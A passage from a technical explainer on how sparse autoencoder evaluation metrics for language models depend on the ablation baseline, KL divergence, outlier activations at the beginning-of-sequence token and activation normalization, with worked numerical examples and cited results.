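A small denominator also magnifies measurement noise. At the attention output of layer 13 in Gemma-7B, zero ablation adds only 0.014 to the loss, so a change of 0.001 in the spliced loss moves the score by 7 points. In the residual stream at the same layer, the same change would move the score by less than a hundredth of a point. One Gated SAE at the attention site scored 63.8% with an L0 of 28.1, while a sparser one scored 76.6% with an L0 of 13.2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute such reversals in their results to training difficulties, but the two spliced losses differ by less than 0.002.

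Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. In Pythia-2.8B, an attention SAE with an L0 of 0.3 had a spliced loss slightly above the zero-ablation loss and scored −3.5%. At the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, two SAEs with an L0 that rounds to zero scored about 121%. The researchers found that their dataset was not identical to Gemma's pretraining data, and that mean ablation at this site lowered the loss on their dataset. An SAE that outputs little more than a constant could therefore lower the loss too. With mean ablation as the baseline, the denominator at this site would be negative and the score meaningless.

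### The dispute over zero ablation

Leo Gao of OpenAI pointed out the weakness of this baseline in April 2024, in a comment on the Alignment Forum post announcing the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. He asked why zero ablation should be the relevant comparison, since it made the loss drastically worse in his experiments. He guessed that GPT-2 would "recover" about 90% of GPT-4's loss on this metric.

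One of the paper's authors agreed that the metric was dubious and preferred mean ablation, especially in the residual stream. But he argued that the choice didn't matter here because the paper compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones on the same scale. Arthur Conmy, another author, said they had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, but also because it is easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires specifying where the mean comes from. He promised that a revised version would list all the losses so that anyone could rescale them.

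The defense holds for ranking SAEs at one hook point. The original and ablated losses are constant there, so loss recovered is a linear function of delta loss, and any baseline worse than the original model gives the same order. But the baseline still affects how large an improvement looks. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, with about 28 active latents each, a ReLU SAE scored 97.2% and a Gated SAE scored 98.5%, even though the Gated SAE's delta loss was about half as large (0.25 against 0.49). The defense also doesn't cover comparisons between layers, sites or papers, or claims that an SAE captures "98%" of a model's behavior.

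### Delta loss and the ratio to the original loss

Delta loss avoids the baseline, and *Gemma Scope* uses it as its primary metric. When measured on the same text, it puts all sites in one model on a common scale. The 1.272 and 0.003 in the Pythia example are direct measures of the harm. Delta loss still depends on which positions receive a reconstruction, including whether the BOS position does.

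Delta loss is hard to judge on its own. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 generally sets a language model back further than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last. The same delta loss can therefore mean minor damage to a small model and severe damage to a large one.

Dividing the spliced loss by the original loss is a simple but imperfect remedy, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. In the invented example, $3.45/3.3$ is an increase of 4.5%. If 1.7 of the 3.3 were unavoidable, the SAE would have added 9.4% to the part that a model can reduce. The percentage also changes with the text. The same delta loss of 0.15 would be 7.5% of an original loss of 2.0.

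Inverting the ratio can cause confusion. In the same example, original loss divided by spliced loss is 95.7%, close to the 95.9% loss recovered under mean ablation, but the two calculations have different meanings. The inverted ratio would be positive even for a model that guessed uniformly, whereas loss recovered is zero for the ablated model.

### Pretraining compute that would give the same loss

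Gao and colleagues proposed expressing the spliced loss in terms of pretraining compute. The evaluator uses the losses of smaller models to estimate how much compute it would take to pretrain a model with the same loss, then divides that estimate by the compute used to pretrain the original model.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) reported that splicing a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 gave the loss expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered with zero ablation. The missing 1.8% therefore corresponds to a tenfold reduction in compute, so even a high loss-recovered score can mean a large degradation in a capable model.

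The conversion needs a scaling curve, which describes how loss falls as compute grows. Suppose the model from the earlier example has a loss proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute (both curves here are invented). A rise in loss from 3.3 to 3.45 then corresponds to training with 41% of the original compute. If instead 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable and the rest is proportional to $C^{-0.15}$, the same rise corresponds to 55%. Both curves pass through the model's actual loss, so an outside evaluator with few smaller models to measure could not easily choose between them.

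In the April discussion, Conmy objected that this metric requires extra compute, since nobody can calculate it from the SAE alone. Gao answered that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one and that many model series already include them. Conmy also objected that the metric would not transfer well between sites, because residual-stream SAEs increase the loss most, but he withdrew this point after Gao's reply. He considered the metric a useful but compute-intensive addition to loss recovered, not a replacement. The extra compute is probably the decisive objection for an auditor without access to the developer's smaller models.

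### Matching the whole output distribution

Cross-entropy loss looks only at the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete distributions. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$ and the spliced model gives it $q_v$, the divergence at one position is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

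The KL divergence is zero only when the two models' output distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, delta loss is zero even though the second most likely token has changed, while the KL divergence is 0.42.

If $t_v$ is the true probability of token $v$ in that context, the expected delta loss is $\sum_v t_v \log(p_v/q_v)$. This equals the KL divergence when the original model's probabilities are exactly right. When they are wrong, splicing can lower the loss while moving the predictions away from the original model's, so delta loss, unlike KL divergence, can be negative.

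Researchers disagree about whether an SAE should match the model's whole output distribution. The argument for this is that a faithful reconstruction should preserve everything the model predicts, including its mistakes. The argument against is that small differences among incorrect tokens may be noise that no one needs to explain, whereas a lower probability for the correct token probably means the SAE has lost something useful. KL divergence partly addresses this objection because it weights each token by its original probability, so changes to originally unlikely tokens count for little. However, KL divergence still lacks an absolute scale, and a large model might lose much of its internal structure before its most common predictions change.

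*ScopeSAE* (2026) shows how far the metrics can diverge. At $k = 64$, its SAE had a negative delta loss, but its KL score was 495, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE, and its normalized squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13. The paper attributes the higher KL score and squared error to its method removing parts of the activation that don't help prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token. That would explain why the loss fell, but an SAE that sharpens a model's predictions describes a somewhat different model. The high KL score is therefore a defect for someone who wants to know why the original model made an error.

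A low average KL divergence can hide damage to a particular skill. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* compared a new kind of SAE with the standard kind on GPT-2, using the ratio of their summed KL divergences as its main metric. The new kind passed a test for being no worse than the standard one on natural text. But on 2,048 prompts that required the model to choose the correct one of two names, the new SAEs distorted its preference for the correct name more than the standard ones did in all three training runs.

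### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

Measuring loss also exposed a problem that variance explained can't detect. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. Both replacements have the same squared error, but in the residual stream the SAE reconstructions raised the loss about two to four times as much as the random points did. KL divergence showed a similar gap. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to fall systematically in directions that affect the model's output.

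Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, questioned the comparison because Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They therefore also drew random errors from differences between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations. On about 2 million tokens, they confirmed Gurnee's gap for his type of random error. With their own types, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE, and nearly the same at layer 6, although how close it was varied considerably between layers.

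Their result makes "pathological" too strong a word, but squared error is still an unreliable measure of harm, because errors of equal length have different effects depending on their direction. For ordinary SAEs, Lee and Heimersheim also found that errors of the same length changed the output more when they came from sparser SAEs. Two SAEs with equal variance explained at one hook point can therefore have different delta losses, and the one with the lower L0 may increase the loss more.

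Other follow-up work also suggests the errors are fairly ordinary. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed most sharply. The sharpest change came at around step 41 for both real activations and their SAE reconstructions, and at around step 52 for random targets. The paper still found a small systematic shift for the reconstructions, which suggests they lose some information.

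*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split SAE errors at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Both parts contributed to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to their size, with perhaps slightly more from the predictable part.

Another response is to train SAEs on model behavior directly. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes SAEs briefly on KL divergence and reports that this reduces it significantly. The paper predicts that ReLU SAEs have more room to improve than TopK SAEs because their reconstructions are initially less accurate. But once KL divergence is part of the training objective, it is no longer an independent check on the SAE. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which minimize KL divergence during training, generally have low KL divergence but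 high squared reconstruction error.

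## What happens when the beginning-of-sequence token is kept in or left out?

Including the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token can raise pooled variance explained from 80% to 98%, or push it below zero, even though it adds only one token per sequence. It can have this much effect because it usually occupies the first position, where the activation in many language models has a norm tens of times larger than that of an ordinary token.

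### Why the first token is an outlier

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) documented these outliers in many models. The paper uses "massive activation" for a single component of a vector with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Here, the term means the whole vector containing such a component. In Meta's LLaMA2-13B, the two largest components at the first token have magnitudes of about 1,264 and 781, while the median is 0.4. They appear abruptly at layer 4, stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers, and shrink in the last few.

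Massive activations hardly vary with the text, and the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at one layer of LLaMA2-13B, the loss on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, rose from 1.59 to 8.65 (converted from the perplexities they report). Setting them to their average values instead left the loss unchanged. They seem to act through attention. An attention head divides a total weight of one among the current and earlier tokens, and once massive activations appear, most of that weight goes to the tokens that carry them.

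The first position suits this role because it is the only one that every token can attend to. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appear at the first token whatever its meaning, so leaving out BOS moves the outlier to the first token of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds massive activations in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated start token. Their direction was nearly the same across inputs and later layers.

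Without BOS, some models don't always have their massive activation at the first position. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B it is at the first full stop instead. Putting BOS at the start moves the massive activation from the full stop to BOS. If BOS comes after the full stop, both tokens have one.

### Five choices behind "we excluded BOS"

A statement that the developers "excluded BOS" can refer to several independent choices:

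1. Whether the evaluator prepends BOS to the text. This can change the activations at every position.
2. Whether the developer trained the SAE on BOS activations. An outside evaluator can't change this, but it largely determines what the other choices do to the figures.
3. Whether BOS counts in FVE and L0. For FVE this includes whether it counts in the mean activation.
4. Whether the spliced run replaces the BOS activation with its reconstruction or keeps the original.
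5. Whether the average loss includes the prediction made at the BOS position.

Evaluators can include or exclude BOS in almost any combination of metrics. For example, an evaluator might leave BOS out of variance explained but still replace its activation with the SAE's reconstruction in the spliced run. The same SAE could then score very well on variance explained and very poorly on loss recovered.

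### One outlier among ordinary tokens

Suppose every ordinary token has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 20, so FVE is 80%. Each sequence also has a first token at a squared distance of 100,000, which the SAE reconstructs with an error of only 10. With the mean held fixed, the pooled figure for sequences of 128 tokens is

$$1 - \frac{127 \times 20 + 10}{127 \times 100 + 100{,}000} = 97.7\%.$$

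The first token accounts for 89% of the variance, although it makes up less than 1% of the tokens. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, it accounts for 49% of the variance, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 89.9%.

The first token raises the pooled figure whenever its own unexplained fraction is below the 20% of the ordinary tokens. Its error can therefore be as high as 20,000, a thousand times that of an ordinary token, before it starts to lower the score. Beyond that point the score falls quickly:

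| First token | FVE at 128 tokens | FVE at 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Counted, error 10 | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Counted, error 10,000 | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Counted, error 150,000 | −35.4% | 15.7% |

The per-token formula is far less sensitive to the first token than the pooled formula. At 128 tokens, it gives 80.2% when the first token's error is 10 and 79.0% when that error is 150,000. The pooled formula is just as stable if the evaluator leaves the first token out.

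Both figures also depend on whether the mean includes the first tokens. Including them moves the mean 1/128 of the way towards them. This adds $100{,}000/128^2$, or 6.1, to the squared distance of every ordinary token from the mean, and raises the per-token figure from 80.2% to about 81%. If the evaluator drops the first tokens from the sums but keeps them in the mean, the pooled FVE of the ordinary tokens is about 81% instead of 80%. The gap widens with shorter sequences or larger outliers.

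The first token usually has less influence on L0. If ordinary tokens activate 60 latents and the first token activates 5, L0 is 59.6 over a 128-token sequence and 59.9 over 1,024 tokens. A first token with no active latents would lower L0 by only about 0.5 at 128 tokens, but one with many active latents can raise it much more. An activation with a huge norm can push thousands of latents above their thresholds in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE that was never trained on such activations. With 5,000 active latents at the first token, L0 would be 98.6 at 128 tokens and 64.8 at 1,024. The L0 of a TopK SAE stays at $k$ whether the first token is included or not.

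### How much error the outliers hide

Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect on real models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the residual stream in the middle of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The training text was 5 million tokens of WikiText, in sequences of at most 128 tokens. Their error figures for GPT-2 imply that a high-norm token's squared distance from the mean is over 1,000 times that of an ordinary token, so the ratio in the worked example is realistic.

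They separate the outliers by direction instead of by token. Massive activations within a model point in nearly the same direction, which therefore becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits exactly:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

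Delisle and Tan call everything outside PC1 "content". Their SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the ordinary FVU understates the content error by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio in all nine models they checked. On about 200,000 held-out tokens, six of the models gave these results:

| Model | PC1 share of variance | FVE | FVE outside PC1 |
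|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

The Qwen SAE has the highest ordinary FVE but the lowest FVE outside PC1, where it leaves 33% of the variance unexplained. The two Gemma SAEs have the lowest ordinary FVE but a higher FVE outside PC1 than the Pythia, Llama and Qwen SAEs. Differences in ordinary FVE across models mostly reflect how large the outliers are.

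PC1 still matters to the language model, so an SAE should get some credit for reconstructing it. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 component with its overall mean, Qwen-2.5-7B's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and GPT-2's rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they used the mean for each token position instead, GPT-2's loss returned to 3.93, and Llama-3.1-8B's also recovered completely. In these two models, a lookup table with one number per position therefore preserves PC1's contribution to prediction, so reconstructing PC1 is very little evidence of how well an SAE decomposes the rest of the activation.

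The dominant direction also uses up latents. On high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1. TopK training doesn't penalize the size of latents, so many different sets of them can add up to the same vector, and each training run can settle on a different one. This affects importance rankings. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance as the increase in loss when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When they left the first position out of the ranking, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining.

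The problem is probably near its worst in these SAEs. The WikiText entries in one of the evaluation sets average fewer than 80 tokens, so first tokens make up a larger share of the data than they would with 1,024-token sequences. The gap is small for many published SAEs, partly because their developers rescale activations or leave out special tokens. Using each suite's own conventions, Delisle and Tan found a median ratio of content FVU to ordinary FVU between 1.02 and 1.05 for Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a suite for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

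### SAEs trained without the outliers

The sign of the effect can reverse if the SAE never saw massive activations in training. Delisle and Tan trained a second set of SAEs after removing every activation whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. They then evaluated both sets on all tokens and on the tokens below the cutoff:

| Model | All tokens, standard SAE | All tokens, filtered SAE | Below cutoff, standard SAE | Below cutoff, filtered SAE |
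|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | −253% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 68.5% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.6% | −544% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

Standard and filtered SAEs perform almost equally well on ordinary tokens, but when all tokens are counted, the filtered SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma do far worse than a constant output would. Excluding high-norm tokens from the evaluation lowers the FVE of the standard GPT-2 SAE by 9 points and raises that of the filtered one by more than 300. If a developer leaves BOS out of training and an auditor includes it in the evaluation, the auditor will therefore report a failure that has little to do with the text a researcher wants to interpret.

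The 90.6% for GPT-2 is probably still too high, because it uses a mean computed with the outliers included, which moves the mean away from the ordinary tokens, as in the worked example. On the same tokens, the FVE outside PC1 is 86.4%. Most of this gap probably comes from the displaced mean, because PC1 held less than 4% of the variance when Delisle and Tan recomputed the principal components of GPT-2's activations without the first position.

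Even within one suite of SAEs, excluding tokens with extreme norms can raise FVE at one layer and lower it at another. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's models, removed activations with extreme norms from the training data but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tested SAEs with 50 active latents on Qwen3-8B, first with all tokens and then without those whose norm was more than five times the median, which were about 0.8% of the tokens. Excluding them raised FVE from −2% to 76% at layer 7, but lowered it from 77% to 67% at layer 18 and from 93% to 72% at layer 30.

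### Replacing the BOS activation in the spliced run

A bad reconstruction of the first token is especially harmful in the spliced run because later tokens attend to it so heavily. For GPT-2, the spliced loss was 5.32 with the filtered SAE and 4.11 with the standard one. For Gemma 2 2B, it was 3.77 with the filtered SAE and 3.04 with the standard one. Both kinds of SAE reconstruct ordinary tokens about equally well, so most of the difference must come from the high-norm tokens.

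The effect on loss recovered is easiest to see with the earlier example of an original loss of 3.3 and a zero-ablation loss of 10. Suppose that an SAE's reconstructions of ordinary tokens add 0.15 to the loss, and that its reconstruction of BOS adds another 1.2, close to the difference in GPT-2. Loss recovered is then

$$1 - \frac{1.35}{6.7} = 79.9\%.$$

If the evaluator keeps the original BOS activation in the spliced run, loss recovered rises to 97.8%. This is the fairer test for an SAE that was never meant to process BOS, but it hides a defect if the developer claims that the SAE covers all positions.

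The ablated run also needs to keep the original BOS activation. Zero ablation at every position deletes the massive activation at BOS, and the LLaMA2-13B experiment suggests that this alone can account for much of the damage. Suppose the ablated loss is only 8 when BOS keeps its original activation. With BOS kept in both runs, loss recovered is $1 - 0.15/4.7$, or 96.8%. Keeping BOS in the spliced run but deleting it in the ablated run gives a higher figure, 97.8%, because the damage from deleting BOS increases only the denominator. For an SAE that reconstructs BOS perfectly, keeping the original activation in both runs instead of in neither lowers the score by one percentage point, since the denominator shrinks and the numerator stays at 0.15.

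Mean ablation has the same problem. It normally replaces each token's activations with one average over all tokens, which reduces the first token's huge components to a small fraction of their size. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations could be set to their mean without harm, but they used the mean of those activations alone.

The last of the five choices usually matters least. The first position can attend only to itself, so its prediction stays the same if it keeps its original activation. Counting that prediction adds one zero to the delta losses being averaged, which lowers the average by less than 1% in a sequence of 128 predictions. If the evaluator replaces the activation, leaving the BOS prediction out of the average removes only that prediction's loss.

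### Is masking the first token enough?

Whether an evaluator can solve the problem by dropping the first position depends on the model. Delisle and Tan recomputed the share of variance on PC1 with different tokens left out, in contexts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
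| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Masking the first position removes the dominant direction in GPT-2, and in Llama when the evaluator prepends BOS. Without BOS, Llama keeps a dominant direction even after masking, which suggests that other tokens become outliers, as in Mistral-7B. Leaving out BOS to avoid the outlier can therefore produce several outliers in less predictable positions. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect comes from the BOS token itself and disappears without it.

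Masking the first position has almost no effect on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia, 2.9% of tokens have very large norms, about twice the 1.4% in GPT-2 on the same text, which may mean that most sequences have a second outlier. This agrees with Sun and colleagues, who sorted models into three groups. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have massive activations only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break. Others, including LLaMA2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, also have them at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

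For the Gemma row with BOS, masking position zero of the array reduced the PC1 share only from 76.5% to 66.7%, while removing special tokens by their identity reduced it to 14.9%. In a separate run with contexts of up to 512 tokens, masking position zero changed nothing. The tokenizer probably padded shorter sequences on the left, so BOS was often not at position zero. A mask should therefore locate BOS by its token ID rather than its position in the array.

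An incomplete mask can leave most of the gap between an SAE's overall FVE and its FVE outside PC1. For a published SAE at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured an FVE of 97.6% on all tokens in 128-token chunks and 96.0% without the first position. Outside PC1, the SAE explained about 80% in both cases. They also left out special tokens when they tested Gemma Scope 2, but one SAE at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B still had an FVE of 93.9% overall and 87.0% outside PC1.

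Masking tokens by norm catches outliers wherever they occur, but the result can depend on the threshold. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, removing tokens with a norm more than ten times the median gave an FVE of 71.7% for the SAE with 50 active latents. A threshold of twenty times the median removed no tokens and left the FVE at 92.6%. At layers 7 and 18, thresholds of five, ten and twenty times the median all removed the same tokens. An evaluator can check for the threshold's effect by reporting the share of tokens removed alongside the threshold.

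### Taking the dominant direction out of the SAE's task

Delisle and Tan propose a correction they call a bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the original PC1 component back to the output. The language model then receives the exact component its attention depends on, and the SAE can use its latents to represent the rest.

The improvement is large only where PC1 is most dominant. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% and the delta loss from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models compared, the error fell by 0.8 to 4.9% and the delta loss by 0.6 to 10.6%. The bypass also made the most important latents much more consistent between training runs in models where they had differed. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, these latents were already consistent without the bypass.

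The bypass creates a new L0 convention, because L0 doesn't count the PC1 component, which adds one number per token. An SAE with 64 active latents and a bypass therefore uses 65 numbers. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 latents to compensate, the reconstruction kept 68 to 80% of its improvement in three models and 99.4% in Qwen.

The bypass doesn't fix FVE as a metric either. Because it copies PC1 exactly, the ordinary FVE for Qwen rises slightly, from 99.96% to 99.98%, even though 22% of the variance outside PC1 remains unexplained. Evaluators still have to report the content figure separately. They can calculate it for a trained SAE from the activations, their reconstructions and PC1, without retraining.

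Evidence on whether the bypass makes latents easier to interpret is mixed. Automated explanations of the most important latents became more accurate for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. In tests that used the latents to classify text, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Rescaling each token separately is another possible remedy, but it also affects the figures.

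### Outlier tokens in image models

Vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, have similar outliers, but at no fixed position. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied them mainly in CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. When the researchers shifted an image's crop by a single patch, the outliers moved unpredictably, even among patches with identical content. A rule based on position would therefore fail, so the researchers identified outliers by norm, using a threshold between 60 and 1,000 chosen for each model.

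They trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 30 active latents on twelve vision models and reported FVU and L0 for all tokens and for the outliers alone. Six of the twelve are shown here, with FVU converted to FVE:

| Model | FVE, all tokens | FVE, outliers | L0, all tokens | L0, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 90.1% | 97.9% | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 82.4% | 95.8% | 29.3 | 14.2 |
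| DINOv2-B | 96.1% | 99.9% | 29.4 | 7.3 |
| DINOv2-G | 93.8% | 99.8% | 30.7 | 28.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 78.5% | 89.9% | 32.3 | 10.2 |
| SigLIP2-G | 88.4% | 99.9% | 30.1 | 10.2 |

In all twelve models, the outliers had a higher FVE and a lower L0 than the full set of tokens, so keeping them in makes these SAEs look both more accurate and sparser. The effect on L0 is small if outliers are rare. If they were 2% of the tokens in CLIP-B/16, leaving them out would raise L0 only from 30.2 to about 30.5. Ro and colleagues don't give figures for the ordinary tokens alone, so the size of the effect on FVE can't be worked out from the table.

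Delisle and Tan estimated the size of the effect in DINOv2-B, at a different layer. They redirected the outliers into an extra token added when the model runs, left that token out of the data, and trained new SAEs on the remaining patches. FVE fell from 98.7% to 58.5%. Outside PC1 it fell only from 65.7% to 57.1%, so most of the 40-point drop came from removing variance that was easy to reconstruct.

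## How does activation normalization change the figures?

Multiplying all activations by one constant leaves variance explained and L0 unchanged if the evaluator adjusts the SAE to match. Rescaling each token separately changes what variance explained measures, because the SAE no longer has to reproduce the length of the activation. Subtracting a mean can leave the metrics unchanged or change what variance explained measures, depending on which mean is subtracted. If an evaluator runs a trained SAE at the wrong scale, L0, variance explained and the spliced loss can all shift, which can make a good SAE look broken.

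### One constant for the whole dataset

Developers rescale activations partly because their norms differ so much between models and layers. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports measured norms of about 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B and 407 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Developers can more easily use the same training settings for both sets of activations if they multiply each set by a constant $s$ that brings its average norm to one.

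If the SAE receives $sx$, the evaluator divides its output by $s$ to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of the original activation. The error and the variance at the two scales are related by

$$\|sx - s\hat{x}\|^2 = s^2\|x - \hat{x}\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|sx - s\mu\|^2 = s^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2.$$

The factor $s^2$ cancels in FVE but not in the raw error. If SAEs for the Mistral and Qwen layers both had an FVE of 80%, and variance grew with the squared norm, the raw error would be about 4,200 times as large for Qwen. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relies mainly on explained variance because its activations were centred but not rescaled, so a raw error would have depended on their scale.

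A developer can also build the constant into the SAE so that it accepts raw activations. To do this, the developer multiplies $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $s$, divides $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ by $s$, and leaves the encoder bias and the thresholds as they are. Every latent then has the same value on $x$ as it had on $sx$, so L0 and the spliced loss do not change.

During training, however, the constant can change the SAE itself. If the decoder directions have unit length, the original training loss at scale $s$ is

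$$s^2\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda s\|f\|_1 = s^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\|f\|_1\right).$$

When activations are ten times larger, the same coefficient therefore penalizes latents only a tenth as strongly, which tends to raise both L0 and FVE. In the earlier shrinkage example with $\lambda = 1$, a latent with a correct value of 1 shrinks to 0.5, but one with a correct value of 10 shrinks only to 9.5.

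Scaling the activations has different effects under other loss formulas. If the developer divides the squared error by the variance, larger activations make the penalty relatively stronger. If the loss uses the length of the error instead of its square, both terms grow in proportion to $s$ and keep the same balance. Readers can therefore infer little about sparsity from a published coefficient without knowing the loss formula and the scale.

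An SAE can also limit the latents instead of rescaling the activations. A tanh function can keep each latent between 0 and 1 while the decoder directions take any length. Training needs noise on the latents, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny latents and very long directions. The SAE still reconstructs the original activation, so its FVE has the usual meaning.

### Errors summed or averaged over dimensions

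Mean squared error has a second scale factor, because some code sums the squared error over the components of each vector and some averages it. Averaging divides the figure by 768 for GPT-2 small and by 512 for Pythia-70M. A summed error of 38.4 per token on GPT-2 small therefore becomes 0.05. If an SAE on each model had the same summed error, the averaged error would be a third lower for GPT-2 small.

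FVE stays the same if the code sums both the error and the variance, or averages both. If it averages the error but sums the variance, the unexplained fraction falls from 20% to 0.026%, so FVE rises from 80% to 99.97%. Averaging only the error term of the training loss also makes the effect of the same $\lambda$ 768 times stronger relative to the error.

"Normalizing each token" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean dividing a vector by its norm, which gives it a squared length of 1, or dividing a centred vector by the standard deviation of its components, which gives it a squared length of 768 in GPT-2 small. Squared error averaged over the components of the longer vectors equals squared error summed over the components of the unit vectors.

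### Subtracting a mean

Subtracting the dataset mean $\mu$ from every activation moves all the points together. Their distances from each other and from the mean stay the same, so the pooled FVE doesn't change if the evaluator adds $\mu$ back after decoding or compares centred vectors with centred reconstructions. L0 doesn't change either, because the encoder bias can absorb the shift:

$$W_{\text{enc}}(x - \mu) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,\mu).$$

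The uncentred formula does change, because its denominator becomes the variance. In the earlier example, it would fall from 95% to the centred 80%.

Gao and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each token's own components, which removes the direction in which all components are equal. Suppose this direction holds 10% of the variance and an SAE has an FVE of 80%. Leaving the direction out lowers FVE to 77.8% if the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and raises FVE to 88.9% if the SAE misses it completely. GPT-2's layer normalization removes the same component before each attention module and MLP, so losing it should do little direct harm to the model's predictions.

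If an evaluator both subtracts the mean and rescales each token's activation to unit norm, the order affects the variance. The activations $(11, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$ have mean $(10, 0)$. Subtracting this mean and then dividing each vector by its norm gives $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which point in opposite directions. Dividing first gives $(1, 0)$ twice and leaves no variance to explain. Published recipes differ in the order they use. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), an analysis of vision-language-action models, subtracts a learned bias before rescaling each vector, while Gao and colleagues rescale first and let the SAE subtract its bias afterwards.

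### Rescaling each token to unit norm

Dividing each activation by its own norm leaves only its direction, $u = x/\|x\|$. The SAE then produces a reconstruction $\hat{u}$ with some length $r$ and some cosine similarity $c$ to $u$. The error at that token is

$$\|u - \hat{u}\|^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

For a given direction, the error is smallest at $r = c$, where it equals $1 - c^2$. If the SAE gets these lengths right, its variance explained is

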